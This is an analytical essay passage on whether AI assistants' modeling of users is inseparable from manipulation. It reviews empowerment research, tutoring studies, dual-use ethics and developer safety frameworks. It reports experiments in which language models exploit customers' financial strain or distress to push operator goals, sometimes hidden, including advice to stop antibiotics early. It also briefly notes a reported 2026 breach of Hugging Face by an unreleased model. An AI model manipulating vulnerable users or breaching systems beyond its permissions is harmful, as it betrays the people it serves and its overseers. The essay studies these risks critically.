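Raising the user's effective empowerment E therefore raises a lower bound on J. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world. This is reasonable for an assistant serving many strangers it knows nothing about, but no individual's goals are spread that way.

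In tests on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen. An assistant that tried to infer its partner's reward scored 39, and one that acted at random scored 69, so a bad guess about the partner's goal was worse than no guess. The partner was a program that imitated human play rather than a person.

### Stopping where the person has a decision to make

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. A common complaint about these tools is that the assistant proposes a long block, the programmer accepts it, and she then spends time repairing the one part that rested on a wrong assumption. Asking her what she wants would interrupt her. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious part and stop.

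Let *x* be the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the programmer would write, and *F* the text that follows later. Her effective empowerment at this point is the information that *x* carries about *F*:

I(x; F) = H(x) − H(x | F) ≤ H(x),

where every term takes the code so far as given. Since entropy is never negative, her control over the program at this point can't exceed H(x), the uncertainty about what she will type. If anyone could guess her next token, typing it gives her almost no control, and the assistant can type it for her without taking a decision away. The bound works in one direction only. A token can be hard to guess and still matter very little, as when a programmer picks a name for a variable.

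To estimate the uncertainty, Ellis and colleagues use the probability that a language model gives to the text the programmer went on to write. They take the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stays above a threshold, 2 to the power −η, where η is a number they choose. Here is an example with four tokens:

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Probability of the suggestion so far |
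|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

With a threshold of 0.5 (η = 1), the suggestion ends after three tokens, because the fourth would bring the total down to 0.31. The fourth token might be where the programmer has to decide what a loop should do with each item.

Ellis and colleagues applied this rule in advance, not while people typed. They took solutions that a Gemma language model from Google had written for 4,138 programming problems, cut each one off at a random point, and trained the assistant to produce the stretch of code that the rule selected. The model that estimated the probabilities saw only the code so far, not the problem, so it had no direct information about what the programmer was trying to do.

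Eighteen programmers then tried the assistant. Each spent 25 minutes on a small Python problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant had no special training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. 78% of the programmers said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015 against an even split). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a 31% higher rate. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, 38% fewer than the other's 333.

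Those figures also imply that participants accepted fewer Empower suggestions in total, about 17 each compared with 21 for the other assistant. They probably liked that Empower interrupted them less and left less to clean up, since they also deleted fewer characters from the suggestions they accepted. Empower gave better help without any model of the individual programmer. But the other assistant had no such model either, so the study doesn't show whether adding one would have helped more.

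The version that people tried was also less cautious than the idea suggests. Ellis and colleagues chose η = 4 for the human study, after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer it. This sets the threshold at about 0.06, so the suggestion in the example above would continue past the fourth token. Their simulations used η = 0.32, a threshold of about 0.8, which would stop the suggestion after the second token.

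The simulations paired the assistants with a second language model playing the programmer. The headline result is that the simulated programmer's success rate rose by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to write a fixed number of tokens. Across all six pairings, the gain over the baseline trained on the next 20 tokens ranged from about 30% to about 190%. In one pairing the success rate rose from 9.7% to 28.2%, which is close to the headline average. In the weakest case, an untrained assistant with a limit of 10 tokens did nearly as well, at 19.8% against 21.8%. All the problems came from competitive programming, where the goal is the same for everyone.

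### Diagnosis in tutoring

Teaching seems to count against this objection. In the previous objection's example, a pupil thinks a quarter is more than a third, and it seems obvious that a tutor who finds this out will teach better than one who doesn't. Researchers on computer tutors assumed this for years and built programs to infer what each pupil believed.

Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989), in *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, tested whether human tutors teach better when they diagnose pupils' errors. Nicolson (1992) describes the design in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*. Some tutors identified the type of error a pupil had made and explained why it was wrong, while others ignored the type of error and explained the correct procedure again. Both groups of pupils did better than pupils who got no extra help, and neither did better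 than the other. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that for rule-based, procedural material, reteaching seems to work as well as diagnosis, so a simple teaching program should do as well as an "intelligent" one.

Nicolson disagreed and ran a small experiment. His arithmetic program, SUMIT, came in two versions. If a child adding 37 and 58 forgot to carry and typed 8 in the tens column, one version reminded her to add the carried 1. The other told her "Bad luck, please try again" and showed the correct method after three errors. A class of nine-year-olds split into two matched groups, and each child had two half-hour sessions of subtraction with one version. The children who got a diagnosis improved by 0.75 standard deviations on a written test and the others by 0.30, but this difference was not statistically significant. The diagnosed group did reduce its systematic mistakes significantly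 more. Most of the effect came from a few children who had started badly, including one who went from 5 correct answers out of 30 to all 30. Nicolson thought that practice with the program mattered more than the diagnosis.

Even if Nicolson is right, his result does not favor a deep user model. SUMIT picked its diagnosis from a list of at most 20 known mistakes for each operation. Apart from the current error, it tracked roughly what level of difficulty suited the child. It did not track whether she was bored, proud or afraid of the teacher. A simple guess about one mistake helped the children who most needed help, which is close to what the objector would predict.

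The early hope of representing everything a pupil knows has also faded. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model* (2010) describes a tutoring program whose model of the pupil is open to negotiation. It cites a 1990 paper by J. A. Self for the view that a complete and correct student model is intractable, and adds that a useful one is still possible. Anyone who claims that good teaching requires a deep user model has to explain how teaching programs have managed with partial ones.

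### Predictable actions and wanted actions

Defenders of inseparability can reply that these methods involve more modeling of people than their names suggest. Empower makes no estimate of the programmer's goal, but it depends entirely on predicting what she will type. A language model can make those predictions only because it has learned from a great deal of text how people write code. Ellis and colleagues even instructed their assistants to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be.

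The objector can answer that these are regularities about programmers in general, so the user model is still shallow. That answer works for stored information but less well for skill, because a general-purpose model has also learned how tired people respond to sympathy.

Prediction also causes a problem unrelated to how the model is stored. Ellis and colleagues expect their method to extend from text to actions, so that the assistant does what a person would predictably do. Ruth predictably takes out a cash advance after a bad week. An assistant that applied the stopping rule to her past behavior would take out the advance for her, and by the entropy calculation she would lose almost no control, since she was about to do it anyway. Similarly, if a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, a tutor that completed her predictable steps would write down her mistakes for her.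 Tests catch many such errors in programming, but Ruth's budget has no tests, and her habits are what she would most like help with.

Empowerment has a related problem, because having more options doesn't always make people better off. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding whether to have a child. Parents have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but few people would want an assistant that discouraged them from having children for that reason. The hovering copilot made the same mistake on a smaller scale by preserving options that landing would have used up.

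The difficulty is sharper for Ruth because some of her good choices involve giving up options. Suppose she asks the app on a calm Sunday to block advances after nine in the evening. The block limits what she can do on Thursday night, so an assistant that maximized her control that night would talk her out of it. Over a longer period the block may increase her control, because each fee she avoids leaves her more money next month. Whether the advance or the block looks empowering therefore depends on the time horizon, which Du and colleagues let the designer choose. A designer who picks a month rather than an evening is judging what is good for Ruth, which the method was supposed to avoid.

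Myers and colleagues also note that it is trivial to flip the sign of their objective, so that the assistant minimizes a person's control, and that someone could use this against political opponents. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a flipped sign therefore applies to empowerment too. But an empowerment assistant with a flipped sign would get in Ruth's way, for instance by hiding menus or blocking transfers, rather than search for the messages that hurt her most, and she would probably notice. Such an assistant is dangerous but further from manipulation, which supports the objector.

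### What a richer user model adds

In response to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Shah gave a more general reason to doubt that shallow models can make assistants very useful. Developers have to pick the behavior they want out of a vast range of possible behaviors, and each bit of information about what people want cuts the remaining range in half. The most useful systems will get the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system with a good idea of what people want already understands people well, so in Shah's view an assistant that avoids modeling them will be limited in how useful it can be.

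The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the user can supply the bits directly. Suppose Ruth asks for a monthly budget, and eight reasonable budgets would fit her income. They differ on whether she keeps her gym membership, whether she pays off her debt first, and whether she sends money to her mother. Three yes-or-no questions settle which one she wants. The app doesn't have to infer anything about her mind, and she can see all the information it uses because she provided it. The drawback is that she has to answer the questions, perhaps again every month. A stored user model saves her that trouble, and much of the practical case for deeper models is that people are impatient with questions.

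The best evidence that richer models help comes from *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It pairs a coding agent, which edits and tests software on its own, with a second agent that only models the user. The second agent keeps three layers of notes: complete records of past sessions, an analysis of the user's intent, preferences and emotional state in each session, and an overall profile. When an instruction is vague, the coding agent can query the second agent about what the user probably means.

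Zhou and colleagues tested the pair on 500 real software problems. They built 15 developer profiles from 453 real coding sessions, then had a language model play developers with those profiles and give vague instructions. The agent without a user model solved 18.1% of the problems and the pair solved 59.7%, though the paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4%. The gap was much smaller on a different test with vague instructions but no profiles or past sessions, where the agent without a user model solved 51.9% and the pair solved 63.4%.

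The big difference appeared on a benchmark with simulated users, which the researchers had designed so that past sessions would matter. An agent solves a problem when its code passes a set of tests. The records of past sessions do not contain the fix for a new problem, but the simulated user has the full description of the problem. Depending on the profile, this user may answer only one question, or refuse to go on if the agent asks too many. So the pair probably did better partly because it knew how to get information out of each user. That is knowledge of how a particular person reacts to different messages, which is part of a response model. If this explanation is right, the strongest evidence that deeper user models improve help is also evidence that they contain something a manipulator could use.

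Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their ordinary work for three weeks. The developers accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions, at least in part. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these suggestions an assistant without a user model would have made. A programmer could have put some of them in a settings file, such as a reminder to add tests for a new function or to keep edits small. It is hard to see how a salesman would exploit coding preferences like these.

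### Where a shallow model is enough

The objection holds where the user can say what she wants and somebody can check the result without knowing her. Examples include conversions, translations, travel directions, bug fixes with tests, and most of what a budgeting app does. The objection also seems to hold for teaching procedures such as arithmetic, though pupils who are badly lost may gain from a narrow diagnosis. In long collaborations with vague instructions, a model of the user's preferences about the work saves a lot of time. That is more than a shallow model, but it need not include her emotions or susceptibilities.

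Counseling is different because the person's mind is the subject of the work. Someone who tells a counselor that she is fine, just tired, has not specified a task, and a counselor who takes her at her word may miss the reason she came. Asking questions helps less here than with Ruth's budget, since people often can't say what is wrong or don't want to. An assistant could still offer general advice on sleep, which would do some good, as a leaflet might, but would fall short of counseling.

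Long-term advice fails the test for another reason. Whether a savings plan is good for Ruth depends on whether she will keep to it, and she may abandon the plan that looks best on paper. The adviser has to predict her behavior over years, including on bad days. Her goals will also change, partly because of the advice. An adviser that knows only her latest request can't tell whether she has changed her mind or is having a bad week.

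The experiments do not cover the harder cases of counseling and long-term advice, where both sides rely on argument. The algebra pupils, the children doing subtraction and the programmers were all working on problems with right answers, where one would expect shallow models to do well.

Ruth's bad Thursdays fall somewhere in between. In the earlier example, knowing which customers were stressed raised the average customer's gain from $1.60 to $2.60. Suppose instead that the app knows only the time of day. Eight in ten stressed customers ask for an advance after nine in the evening, but only one in ten calm customers do. If the helper advises everyone who asks after nine to wait, the average customer gains $2.22. The time of day therefore provides about 60% of the benefit of knowing who is stressed, with no model of anyone's mind.

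This result supports the objection, but the lender can use the time of day too. If it sends the appeal to stress to everyone who asks after nine, it earns about $5.89 per customer instead of $5. This gain is also about 60% of what it gained from knowing about stress.

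## Third objection: every capability can be used for good or ill

The third objection is that almost every useful capability can also be used for harm, so calling user modeling "dual-use" doesn't distinguish it from other capabilities. Someone who can write can forge a letter, a chemist who can make fertilizer can make a bomb, and a programmer who can repair a network can break into one. Similarly, the clock in Ruth's phone is useful to both the lender and the helper, but that isn't a reason to deny budgeting apps access to the time. On this view, harm comes from particular people using a capability in particular situations, and society should try to prevent those uses.

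An objector can accept that anyone who builds a helpful assistant has very nearly built a manipulative one, but deny that this is a special reason to worry, since other useful things, such as kitchen knives, can also be used to do harm.

Unlike the other critics, neither the objector nor Garrabrant expects a clever design of the user model to protect Ruth. Garrabrant would keep some AI systems from modeling humans at all, while she would let systems model people and act against whoever misuses the result.

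### When a possible bad use counts

The label "dual-use" has a history in arms control and biology, where scholars encountered the objector's point long ago. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe Australian scientists who wanted to control plagues of mice with an infectious contraceptive. The scientists spliced one gene into a mild mousepox virus and accidentally made a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The same technique might produce a smallpox virus that overcomes vaccination. The scientists meant no harm, and the dilemma arose from what others might do with their result. Miller and Selgelid therefore distinguish the original users of research from its secondary users, who use it for another purpose.

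If any possible bad use made an item dual-use, scissors would count. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, says that such a category would be unmanageably large and useless for regulation. He proposes that an item is dual-use only if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. Whether an item qualifies can change with time and place. Car bombs were a greater threat in Northern Ireland than in Iceland, and Forge remarks that scissors become dual-use at the airport security screen and stop being so at the baggage claim exit. Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the supply of ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, because people have made bombs from it.

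In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) similarly holds that a dual-use problem arises only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether a researcher may go ahead.

The objector is right that nearly everything is "dual-use" in the loosest sense, but these definitions already allow for that. Under them, the question is whether somebody has the motive and the means to misuse user modeling. Forge's own wording would exclude user modeling because he limits the category to weapons. That limit suits arms control, but it is no reason to think other serious harms matter less.

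Once we drop the limit, Ruth's lender meets the condition more easily than most of Forge's examples. A terrorist who wants to use the mousepox result has to obtain smallpox, a laboratory and some training. The lender already has the assistant, a year of Ruth's messages and a way to reach her at any hour, and it earns a fee each time she borrows. The company that set up the assistant to help Ruth can become the secondary user by changing the assistant's instructions, so it doesn't have to steal anything from the original user.

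The same literature also suggests that accepting inseparability does not solve the problem. According to *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, the dilemma arises when the same work can be used for good or harm and it is not always clear how to prevent misuse without losing the benefit. If developers could easily remove the harmful part, they would. On this view, inseparability is part of what makes the problem hard, so an objector who concedes it still has to explain how society will handle the harmful uses.

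### Harm that depends on context

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an explanation of this kind for language models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They discuss phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or opening a harmful attachment. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email itself is ordinary. It might say that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are in the attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

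They conclude that most defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defenses are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They make the same argument about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

The messages to Ruth seem to fit this pattern. Any friend might send "You've had a horrible week," and a filter that blocked it would also block many kind messages. The sentence does harm only because a lender sends it with an offer of an expensive advance.

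However, the argument depends on the model lacking context, and a budgeting assistant has Ruth's account, her past messages and the operator's instructions. That is most of what it would need to work out that the advance will hurt her. An operator could get around this by asking a model for ten warm messages to tired customers, without mentioning loans, and having ordinary software send them alongside the offer. The model would then lack the context, like the one writing phishing emails. But messages written in advance cannot respond to what Ruth types back.

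Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to misuse by people, and think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried partly about accidents, such as a bug that turns a helpful system into a manipulative one. The kitchen knife is a poor comparison for these accidents because knives don't develop new purposes while being made.

Whether a developer should restrict a model anyway depends on how much people lose when the capability is removed. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first treated sexual images of people who have not consented as an exception to their rule. They later corrected it, accepting that a model cannot detect whether someone consented, so it can refuse such images only by refusing all sexual images. Many developers accept that loss, but almost nobody would accept a model that refuses to write emails.

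By that standard, the case for restricting user modeling varies by product. A budgeting app loses little if it keeps no record of moods, but a counseling service would be pointless without one. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor's own correction seems to support this.

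Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend measuring *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. By this measure, the invented customers from the earlier examples favor the objector. When the lender sends everyone the plain comparison, the average customer gains $1.60. When the lender knows only the time and sends everyone who asks after nine in the evening the appeal to stress, the average customer loses about $3.45. When it knows exactly who is stressed, the average customer loses $4.40. Knowing the time is enough to cause about 84% of the damage, and knowing who is stressed adds the remaining 16%.

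This result depends on how well the clock predicts stress in the example. Loneliness or fear of a landlord may not follow the time of day as closely, and then a system that reads people's messages would add more. Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly published models added little risk in finding software flaws. But Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes AI models as very effective at finding and exploiting such flaws, and says attackers are currently ahead.

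### Five questions about four capabilities

If the objector is right, user modeling should closely resemble other capabilities that have harmful uses. The table compares it with three of them, including encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The entries describe the usual case, and most have exceptions.

| | Modeling a user's mind | Finding flaws in code | Hazardous biology | Encryption |
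|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers withhold the harmful part on its own? | Some stored facts, but hardly the skill | Partly | Partly | No |
| Is the person served also the target? | Often | No | Rarely | No |
| Does the target's own feedback reward the harm? | It can | No | No | No |
| Can the target notice the harm? | Often not | Usually, sometimes late | Yes, but perhaps not its source | Yes if a criminal locks their files, no if it hides a plot |
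| Who is the likely misuser? | The operator, sometimes the user or the system | The user, sometimes the system | The user | The user |

The objector has the stronger argument about withholding the harmful part. Fixing a security flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, though a developer can still restrict the later step of writing a working attack. In biology, Miller and Selgelid repeat the US National Research Council's list of seven "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or a disease easier to transmit, which gives regulators something definite to restrict. Yet they also point out that researchers preparing a defense against a biological weapon need to know how the microbe evades the immune system, as do the weapon's designers. The harmful use is even harder to separate in encryption, because a cipher weak enough for the police to break is also weak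 enough for a thief to break.

User modeling falls somewhere in the middle. A developer can delete the record of Ruth's borrowing or her fondness for compliments, but not the general skill of working out what people think. Ward gives one reason the skill has to stay. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning, a speaker means something by intending the listener to recognize that intention. If that is right, an assistant with no model of other people's mental states could not communicate in the full sense.

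Forge distinguishes between things and knowledge. A government that fails to control the supply of fertilizer once can still control it later, but once people know how to make a weapon, it can't take that knowledge back. A stored profile of Ruth is like the fertilizer, because the operator can delete it or a court can order it to. The skill of modeling users is more like the knowledge, because, as Rescorla notes, developers have already published capable models that anyone can run without the original restrictions.

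The comparison goes the other way when we consider who the target is. A company that pays someone to look for flaws in its code is not normally harmed by the search, nor is a person normally harmed by encrypting her messages. Ruth, however, is both the assistant's customer and the lender's target, and she gave the assistant her messages because she wanted help.

Miller and Selgelid give a closer example from biology, in which a drug supplier releases a microbe so that sick people will buy the cure. The supplier's customers are also its victims, but it has to commit a very serious crime to harm them, while the lender only has to choose one message instead of another. User modeling can also work like the other capabilities, for instance when a user asks an assistant to write a message that will make her sister feel too guilty to refuse a loan. The target is then a third person, so the phishing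 comparison fits well.

When the user is the target, her approval may reward what harms her. Developers often train assistants on what users like, and someone who borrows after a warm, flattering conversation may rate it highly that evening, before the fee affects her the next month. By contrast, a hospital would never give a good rating to an attacker who had locked its computers. This difference matters for the accidental version of the inseparability argument, because the developer and the operator could both mean well and still reward manipulation. The next section describes research on whether this kind of training can teach a model to single out susceptible users.

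Ruth may also fail to notice what happened. She will see the fee on her statement, but she won't know that the app chose its wording because she was stressed, or that another customer was advised to wait. Nagging and guilt trips are easier to spot. A society that relies on punishing bad conduct can usually count on victims to report knife attacks, burglaries and computer break-ins, but it loses this main source of information when victims don't know they were manipulated.

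The last row also affects which safeguards work. Much of the usual protection against misuse means monitoring users and deciding whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor favor monitoring requests, suspending accounts and prosecuting offenders. In Ruth's case, the likely misuser is the operator, a paying customer of the model's supplier. The supplier can monitor operators, but it would lose money by dropping them, and it can't monitor an operator that runs a published model on its own machines.

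The system itself could also misuse a capability, though that risk is no longer unique to user modeling. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The comparison with hacking therefore gives less support than it once did to the objector's view that people are the danger.

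### Looking at many conversations

Garrabrant worries that nobody can tell helpful modeling from manipulation, and this worry seems to apply to the objector's remedy. If an overseer can't distinguish the two, a rule against manipulation will be hard to enforce.

But the people enforcing such a rule don't have to rely on a single conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that investigating an account afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and a later event may reveal what they were for. One accepted advance doesn't show what the app was trying to do, but an auditor looking at 100 stressed customers could easily tell. With the earlier invented figures, the auditor would expect about 5 advances if the app advised them to wait and 40 if it appealed to their stress.

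This works only if the auditor can get the records and knows which customers were stressed. It also needs a comparison, since a fair loan at a good price might attract 40% of customers for good reasons. A lender could also hide some of the effect by using the appeal on fewer people. Still, the auditor could catch manipulation without reading the model's internals. Garrabrant's claim was about very advanced systems, which might behave well while somebody was checking. It is much weaker for a lender that has to sell advances every week to make money.

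### Salespeople, doctors and friends

The objector will say that we have met this problem before in people. A good salesman reads his customers, a doctor knows what frightens her patients, and an old friend of Ruth's knows exactly what to say to make her borrow. We still want doctors to understand fear, so we have rules on how people may use what they know, such as the law against fraud and the duty of confidentiality. Friends also stop speaking to someone who betrays one of them.

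The comparison is good, but the rules for people do more than forbid bad conduct. Many countries restrict drug makers' payments to doctors for prescribing their products, even when the drug is right for the patient. These rules are meant to keep someone who knows a patient's fears from having a financial reason to exploit them. Professional codes discourage therapists from going into business with patients for much the same reason.

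Under this approach, a company that holds a record of Ruth's moods could not earn a commission when she borrows. The rule would leave the assistant's abilities alone, which should satisfy the objector, and an inspector could enforce it by reading a contract. A real drawback is that some apps fund free budgeting with fees on advances. Accepting the rule also means giving up part of the original objection, because restricting who may profit from a deep user model before anybody has misused one treats that model as unusually risky, much as we treat a doctor's knowledge of her patients.

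Software can also be easier to redirect than people. A company that wants its thousand salespeople to target stressed customers has to train them, and some will refuse or talk to a journalist. An operator can change one line in an assistant's instructions, and every copy will follow it the same evening if the model complies. But that line is in writing, and a regulator with the power to demand it could learn more from it than from interviewing the salespeople, so software may be easier to police in this respect.

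Ruth also knows that a salesman is selling, but an assistant that has helped her with bills for a year appears to be on her side, and she doesn't normally see the operator's instructions. Requiring the app to disclose its commission would help, although a tired person at ten at night may not pay much attention to the disclosure.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind track

Large AI developers publish frameworks listing the capabilities they will measure and the safeguards they will add when a model becomes too capable. Two of the largest developers have handled the question differently in their frameworks.

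In the first version of its framework, a beta, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and a category for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It removed persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached the "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In the new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

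- There is a plausible route from the capability to a severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available before advanced AI.
- People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

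OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It doesn't explain further, but the reasoning is easy to follow for consumer manipulation. At $200 each, the damage would reach $200 billion only if a billion people in Ruth's position took the advance. The losses would also build up slowly, and refunds would reverse many of them.

OpenAI still tracks biological and cybersecurity capabilities, which it describes as both useful and dangerous. Biological capability can lead to cures as well as weapons, and cybersecurity capability can protect systems as well as attack them. Being dual-use therefore does not exempt a capability from tracking, so the decision is not an application of the dual-use objection, though it can look like one. OpenAI does agree with the objector about remedies, since it says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing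 capability. For persuasion, it relies on usage rules, including a ban on political campaigning with its products, and on investigating misuse. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

Critics objected to the change. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe quoted by Fortune (2025), said that persuasion might now become a wider societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, grants that many problems of persuasion need a response from society but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. It argues that OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion among its *research categories*, a second list for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

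That second list does contain some manipulation. One entry covers a model that undermines its safeguards, for instance by deceiving people, and another covers long tasks that a model carries out alone, including "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access or information) when needed. OpenAI therefore watches for manipulation of overseers and attack victims, but it dropped the category that would have covered a model manipulating its own user.

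The framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, after the breach and signs that its Astra model was nearing the highest level of cybersecurity risk. On September 1, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and the page still linked to the company's 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite concern cybersecurity and control of its own models, so they offer little ground for expecting persuasion to return to it.

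Google DeepMind moved the other way. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a new "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. A model can therefore reach the level without ever having manipulated anyone outside a test. The company has also run experiments with more than 10,000 people, and it measures both how well a model manipulates and how often it tries to.

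King separates beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. These definitions pair honest methods with good results and exploitative methods with bad ones, so they leave out cases such as a friend who manipulates someone into staying away from an abusive partner, or a lender who is honest about a loan's terrible price. This may not matter much for setting a danger level, since the company only has to recognize the worst cases.

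Google DeepMind's level counts against the claim that persuasion is too vague to test or too ordinary to track. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI set its threshold in the wrong place, because Google DeepMind also requires severe harm. Ruth's loss would probably fall below both companies' thresholds, which leaves her with ordinary consumer law. The FTC's case against Cleo AI concerned misleading claims about advances and obstacles to cancelling. A warm, truthful message sent on a bad Thursday, with an easy way to cancel, would support neither charge.

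## Experiments on the same fact used for and against a user

A regulator who still wanted to act against such a message would have to show that the app used Ruth's stress to sell her the advance. If the operator denied responsibility, the regulator would also have to show that the operator had told the app to sell. Recent experiments bear on both points by testing whether language models use the same fact about a person both for and against her, and how much of the difference an outsider can see.

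Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test, and the earlier example of an airline assistant using a customer's tight budget to promote a voucher comes from their work. The voucher was worth $150 and the refund $420. With no operator goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. A single example could be a fluke, so they made the same comparison with 15 language models and 540 everyday decisions.

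### Customers who differ by one sentence

The decisions came from 12 areas of life, including health, insurance, housing and travel. Each involved a fictional company, a customer and two options. Jiang and colleagues first asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, without giving it an operator goal. They kept a decision for a model only if at least 12 answers clearly chose an option and at least 80% of those chose the same one. Then they made the other option the operator's goal, so a model that argued for the goal was arguing against its own advice.

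The customer disclosed in her message that she was anxious, was short of money, knew little about the subject, or had nobody to talk the decision over with. Each message had a matched control in which she stated the opposite in one sentence, for example that money was not an issue. The operator's instructions came in five versions. One contained no goal, and the others stated a goal plainly, presented it as approved company policy, offered the assistant a reward for achieving it, or required the assistant to keep it hidden. There were two replies to each combination, for a total of 619,600.

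Two other language models then judged whether each reply steered the customer toward the goal, and whether it exploited her disclosed situation, meaning that any sentence used it as a reason or as pressure to go along. Expressing sympathy, explaining costs, and using her situation as an argument against the goal did not count as exploitation. The judges agreed well on steering (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on exploitation (0.60). When they agreed with each other, their label matched that of two human annotators 96% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because it excludes replies on which the two humans disagreed.

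To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues used a *difference-in-differences*:

τ = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

V is the share of replies that exploit the situation of a vulnerable customer, and C is the same share for her matched control. The subscript is 1 when the operator has a goal and 0 when it has none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal raises the share from 2% to 22% for customers who are short of money, and from 1% to 10% for customers who say money is no issue. Then τ is (22 − 2) − (10 − 1), or 11 percentage points. The second bracket subtracts the increase among controls, because a goal makes an assistant pushier with everybody. For example, it may tell a customer with plenty of money that she can easily afford the upgrade, which also uses her situation.

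### Which facts the models exploited

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal. The nine open-source models argued for the goal option in 14% of replies when given no goal, 54% when the operator stated one plainly and 69% when the operator added a reward. The table gives τ in percentage points, averaged over the models in each group.

| What the customer disclosed | Open-source, plain goal | Open-source, hidden goal | Closed-source, plain goal | Closed-source, hidden goal |
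|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Financial strain | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 14.9 |
| Low knowledge | −3.4 | −0.7 | −6.8 | −1.5 |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

The effect of financial strain is the most robust, since it persists even when the assistant has to hide its goal. The effect of distress is also robust when the assistant doesn't have to hide its goal, but it disappears in the open-source models when the goal is hidden. An assistant trying to sound neutral may drop its emotional appeals before it stops mentioning monthly payments.

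The figures for low knowledge and isolation mean only that the goal did not make the models exploit these customers more than customers who said the opposite, not that the models left these customers alone. When models exploited a customer's isolation, they most often offered the company's help as something she could rely on. Low knowledge even has negative values, perhaps because a customer who says she knows the subject is easy to flatter.

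The effect also depends on the operator's goal. In the open-source models, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points when the goal was to get the user to choose a costlier or faster option, but by only 1.7 points when it was to get them to skip a protection, such as an inspection or a medical check. Financial strain showed the opposite pattern, raising exploitation by 5.7 points for costlier or faster options and 12.7 for skipping protection. This makes sense, because a tight budget is a better argument for going without something than for buying an upgrade. In one case, the goal given to Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was to get a waiter to stop his antibiotics on day 4 of 10. Its reply expressed sympathy about money and described the remaining pills as mostly an expensive precaution.

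The experiment demonstrates the first sense of inseparability, shared information, very clearly, because the same model received the same sentence about the same customer and used it differently when the operator's instructions differed. But it is better evidence about manipulation than about help. Almost anyone should prefer $420 to $150, so the airline customer could have got good advice without mentioning her budget. Someone who thinks a shallow user model is enough for most help could accept the results and conclude that assistants should discourage such disclosures.

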